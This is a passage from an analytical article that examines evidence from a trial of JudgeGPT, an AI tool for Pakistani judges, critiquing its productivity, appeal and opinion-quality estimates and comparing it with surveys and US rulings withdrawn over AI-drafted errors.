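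A fifth is a large share for a tool meant to support judges. At that rate, roughly 75,000 of the 377,721 prompts users had sent by May 2026 asked for substantive work. Some may have been course exercises rather than real cases. JudgeGPT received 28,703 prompts in March 2024, when the first course began, and fewer than half as many in April.

Judges with targeted training used the tool more to improve and summarise text, and less for general legal questions, than judges with generic training. Their course had warned that such questions are especially likely to produce hallucinations. This is encouraging, because a judge can check an edit to their own paragraph in seconds but may need an hour to check a general statement of law.

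A judge who asks JudgeGPT for a ruling may not rely on the answer. They might be testing a conclusion they have already reached, or they might read the answer and reject it. Another judge might ask a general legal question, get a wrong answer and decide the case on that basis. The classification would count the first judge as delegating and the second as only seeking information.

### Did courts resolve more cases?

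Pakistan's official court statistics count resolved cases by district rather than by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated what share of each district's judges had taken the course in March 2024. They then examined whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases that year, compared with their own record in 2021–2023. Their main estimate was:

extra cases resolved in 2024 = 9,239 × share of judges trained in March 2024

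In the median district, the share was about 20%. This gives 9,239 × 0.20 = 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201.

This estimate does not include the control group, because its course began in February 2025 and the court statistics end in December 2024. The same is true of the 180 judges who got JudgeGPT with generic training. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without targeted training, but the trial showed this only for use of the tool. Nobody has measured how access with generic training affected the number of cases resolved.

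The 979 early volunteers were randomly selected for training in March, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. For example, if two districts each had 20 judges, and 16 volunteered in one and 4 in the other, giving half the volunteers the early course would train 8 judges (40%) in the first district and 2 (10%) in the second. The whole gap would come from the number of volunteers. Districts with many volunteers may also have had energetic chief judges, better computers or their own plans to reduce the backlog.

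The main estimate adjusts for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, but not for the number of volunteers. Districts with many volunteers also had more judges who took the course in September, so those judges may account for some of the extra cases. A fairer test would compare districts where the same share of judges had volunteered, so that they differed only in the outcome of the lottery.

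Several checks by Mehmood and colleagues support their result. Before the trial, districts with high and low shares looked similar, and their numbers of resolved cases were not moving apart. The estimate also stayed positive when the team left out any one region. These checks make lasting differences between districts an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out some other change in 2024.

Courts across Pakistan closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. When the national total rises by about half in a year, as it did in 2024, a district that normally closes 100,000 cases might gain 50,000, while one that closes 10,000 might gain 5,000. The analysis subtracts the same number from every district to allow for the national trend. If large districts also scored higher on the measure of trained judges, their ordinary growth could look like an effect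 of JudgeGPT.

The published summary statistics make this a serious concern. They list a share of trained judges from 0 to 48, with an average of 1.68, although a share cannot be greater than 1. The median is 0.20, the same figure the team used to calculate the 1,848 extra cases, so this seems to be the variable in the analysis. A value of 48 would make sense as a number of judges. If the analysis used it as a share, the formula would predict about 443,000 extra cases for that district, 15 times the average district's yearly total. A few large districts could then have determined the whole estimate.

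The problem may be only a mistake in the summary table. In a separate analysis, the team used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share, and controlled for court size. The effect was still positive but much less certain, and with all the controls it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The estimate is also surprisingly large given how little judges used the tool. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that a judge with JudgeGPT resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. From March to August 2024, when nearly all users were judges from the first course, JudgeGPT received 82,720 prompts, or about 28 per judge per month. Each prompt would therefore have to account for more than one extra case. A judge could have reused one drafted order in many similar cases, or learned something from the course that saved time without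 the tool, but the mismatch is still a reason to want stronger evidence.

The widely reported saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on this estimate. The team calculated that eight judges with JudgeGPT could do the work of ten without it, then compared the tool's running costs with the two salaries saved. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing and maintaining the tool, and no court has reduced its number of judges.

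The economist David Autor, who was not involved, told IEEE Spectrum that he found the 6.3% figure credible. The tool plausibly saved time, since one judge described spending hours on searches that now take a single prompt. But the size of the gain is much less certain than the published margin of error implies.

### Appeals and the quality of opinions

Faster decisions could be worse, so Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals. Litigants filed an average of 19.4 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. At the median share of trained judges, the estimated fall is about 0.2 appeals per 1,000 cases, or less than 1%. Several of the team's checks suggest that this fall could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the appeal rate did not rise.

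The appeal rate can stay flat even if some rulings get worse, because it also depends on which cases the courts resolve. Suppose the 6.3% increase in resolved cases came entirely from simple cases that nobody appealed. The rate would fall from 19.4 to 18.2 with no change in the quality of rulings. The reported rate was about 19.2, so appeals in the other cases would have risen by about 5%. The published figures can't show whether this happened.

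Data on how often higher courts overturned the rulings would be more informative. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet collect it and expect that it may take several years to become available. Even then, it would cover only the small minority of rulings that litigants appeal.

The team also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after their courses. Trial court opinions in Pakistan are not systematically available in digital form, so the judges submitted their own as part of the course. The main quality comparison covers only 259 of the 1,559 judges, and they may have submitted opinions they were proud of.

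Detection software classified about 15% of the text in the control group's later opinions as AI-generated. The figure was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training. This suggests that some of the tool's text reached rulings, though a more cautious test could not rule out chance. The control group's 15% is further evidence that its judges used other AI tools, unless the software mistook human writing for AI text.

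To measure quality, the team had GPT-5-mini compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time for the control group. The model could also declare a tie, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the opinions got worse. This difference between the groups, too, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

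Two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. When neither side declared a tie, the lawyers agreed with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. Guessing would produce agreement of about 50%. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to judge these texts roughly as a lawyer would, but it could still be biased towards AI-written prose. Such a bias could explain some of the 29% of comparisons in which it disagreed with the lawyers, and it would favour the judges who used JudgeGPT most.

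A bigger limitation is that neither the model nor the lawyers checked whether the rulings were right. They compared the opinions on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning, using only the text. An opinion can do well on all three and still omit a binding precedent or misstate what a witness said. The examiners in Poland could spot a ruling that addressed the wrong problem because they knew the exam question, but a reader with only the opinion might miss it.

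The results are evidence against some fears. Opinions did not become longer or harder to read, and the team found no significant change in biased language about gender or religion. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology, told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had shown judges could handle more cases, but that it was "not that clear" whether the quality of justice had improved.

### Did judges follow wrong advice?

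None of the trial's analyses measures agreement with correct advice or error recovery. The model that classified the chats received only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's answers. Nobody marked the answers as right or wrong, or compared them with the rulings that followed. The trial therefore also doesn't show how often rulings matched the tool's answers, which the Dane County trial did measure for the PSA.

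Productivity gains can't show whether judges catch errors in a language model's drafts, because careless acceptance also saves time. Suppose two judges each receive 100 draft rulings, 10 of them wrong. A careful judge spends 40 minutes on each draft and corrects six of the errors, while a hasty judge spends 10 minutes on each and corrects none. The hasty judge resolves four times as many cases per hour, so judging by productivity alone, the tool would seem to have helped that judge more.

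If litigants rarely appeal, these two judges would have almost the same appeal rate. Suppose litigants appeal 3% of wrong rulings and 1.9% of right ones, which is realistic where about 2% of all rulings are appealed. The careful judge, who gets four rulings in 100 wrong, would face 19.4 appeals per 1,000 cases, and the hasty judge, who gets ten wrong, would face 20.1. If only a fifth of the judges in a district had the tool, a difference of this size would change the district's overall rate by about 0.1 appeals per 1,000 cases.

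Litigants may also be less likely to appeal a mistaken ruling if it is well written. A litigant who loses and reads a confident opinion with several citations may decide that an appeal is pointless. If JudgeGPT made weak rulings more persuasive, appeals could fall even as errors increased.

The platform stored the judges' conversations, so the team may already have the data for a first answer. Researchers could sample prompts about real cases, ask Pakistani lawyers to mark JudgeGPT's answers, and match each answer to the judge's ruling. They could then calculate how often judges accepted sound answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. This would be the first estimate of error recovery from working courts, though it would be weaker than an experiment that controlled the errors, because judges may ask for help mainly in hard cases.

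The results would apply only partly to newer tools. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Ash said in August 2026 that the team had since updated the model and the database. Current models make fewer legal mistakes, which should raise accuracy if judges check the answers as carefully as before, but judges who have seen hundreds of good answers may check less.

### Surveys and pilots

Evidence from other countries mostly concerns how many judges use AI rather than what happens when they do. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) describes courts in Brazil, China and the United States adopting AI for judicial work, court management and dealing with the public. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen also found American courts using AI for both administrative and judicial tasks.

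The survey of US federal judges that Ho and Martin cite is better than most because it used a random sample. However, only 112 of the 502 judges contacted (22%) replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used AI in their work. The share for the whole sample would be about 13% if none of the other 390 judges had used it, and about 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to reply.

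In that survey, 22% of judges used AI weekly or daily, compared with 55% of the control group in Pakistan. The judges in Pakistan had all volunteered for a course on technology, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. The gap may also reflect Pakistani judges' heavier workload. Neither figure separates judges who ask AI to correct grammar from those who ask it to decide a motion.

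The Los Angeles pilot could provide more useful evidence. The court could keep every AI draft of a tentative ruling and compare it with the ruling the judge issued. Someone would also have to check the drafts for legal errors, ideally without seeing the judge's edits. The amount of editing alone would not show whether the judge had reviewed a draft well, since a judge may rewrite its style but keep its mistake, or rightly leave a good draft alone.

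### Rulings that judges withdrew

Two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, they explained that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT to draft one ruling, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the other. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

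These cases show that AI errors can get through a judge's chambers and into a published ruling. They are weaker evidence on whether written reasoning misleads judges who examine it, because the usual checks had not taken place. They resemble failures of office procedure more than the experiments in which people read a wrong argument and accepted it.

No one can calculate an error rate from published cases, because both the number of AI-assisted rulings and the number that contain errors are unknown. If judges issued 10,000 AI-assisted rulings and one in ten of the faulty ones became public, two known cases would imply 20 faulty rulings, a rate of 0.2%. If judges issued only 1,000 such rulings and one in a hundred of the faulty ones became public, the same two cases would imply 200 faulty rulings, a rate of 20%.

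Published cases also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove, such as invented quotations. If an AI draft leaves out an important precedent, the omission looks like an ordinary judicial mistake. The losing side may appeal, but nobody outside the judge's chambers is likely to learn that the mistake came from a language model.
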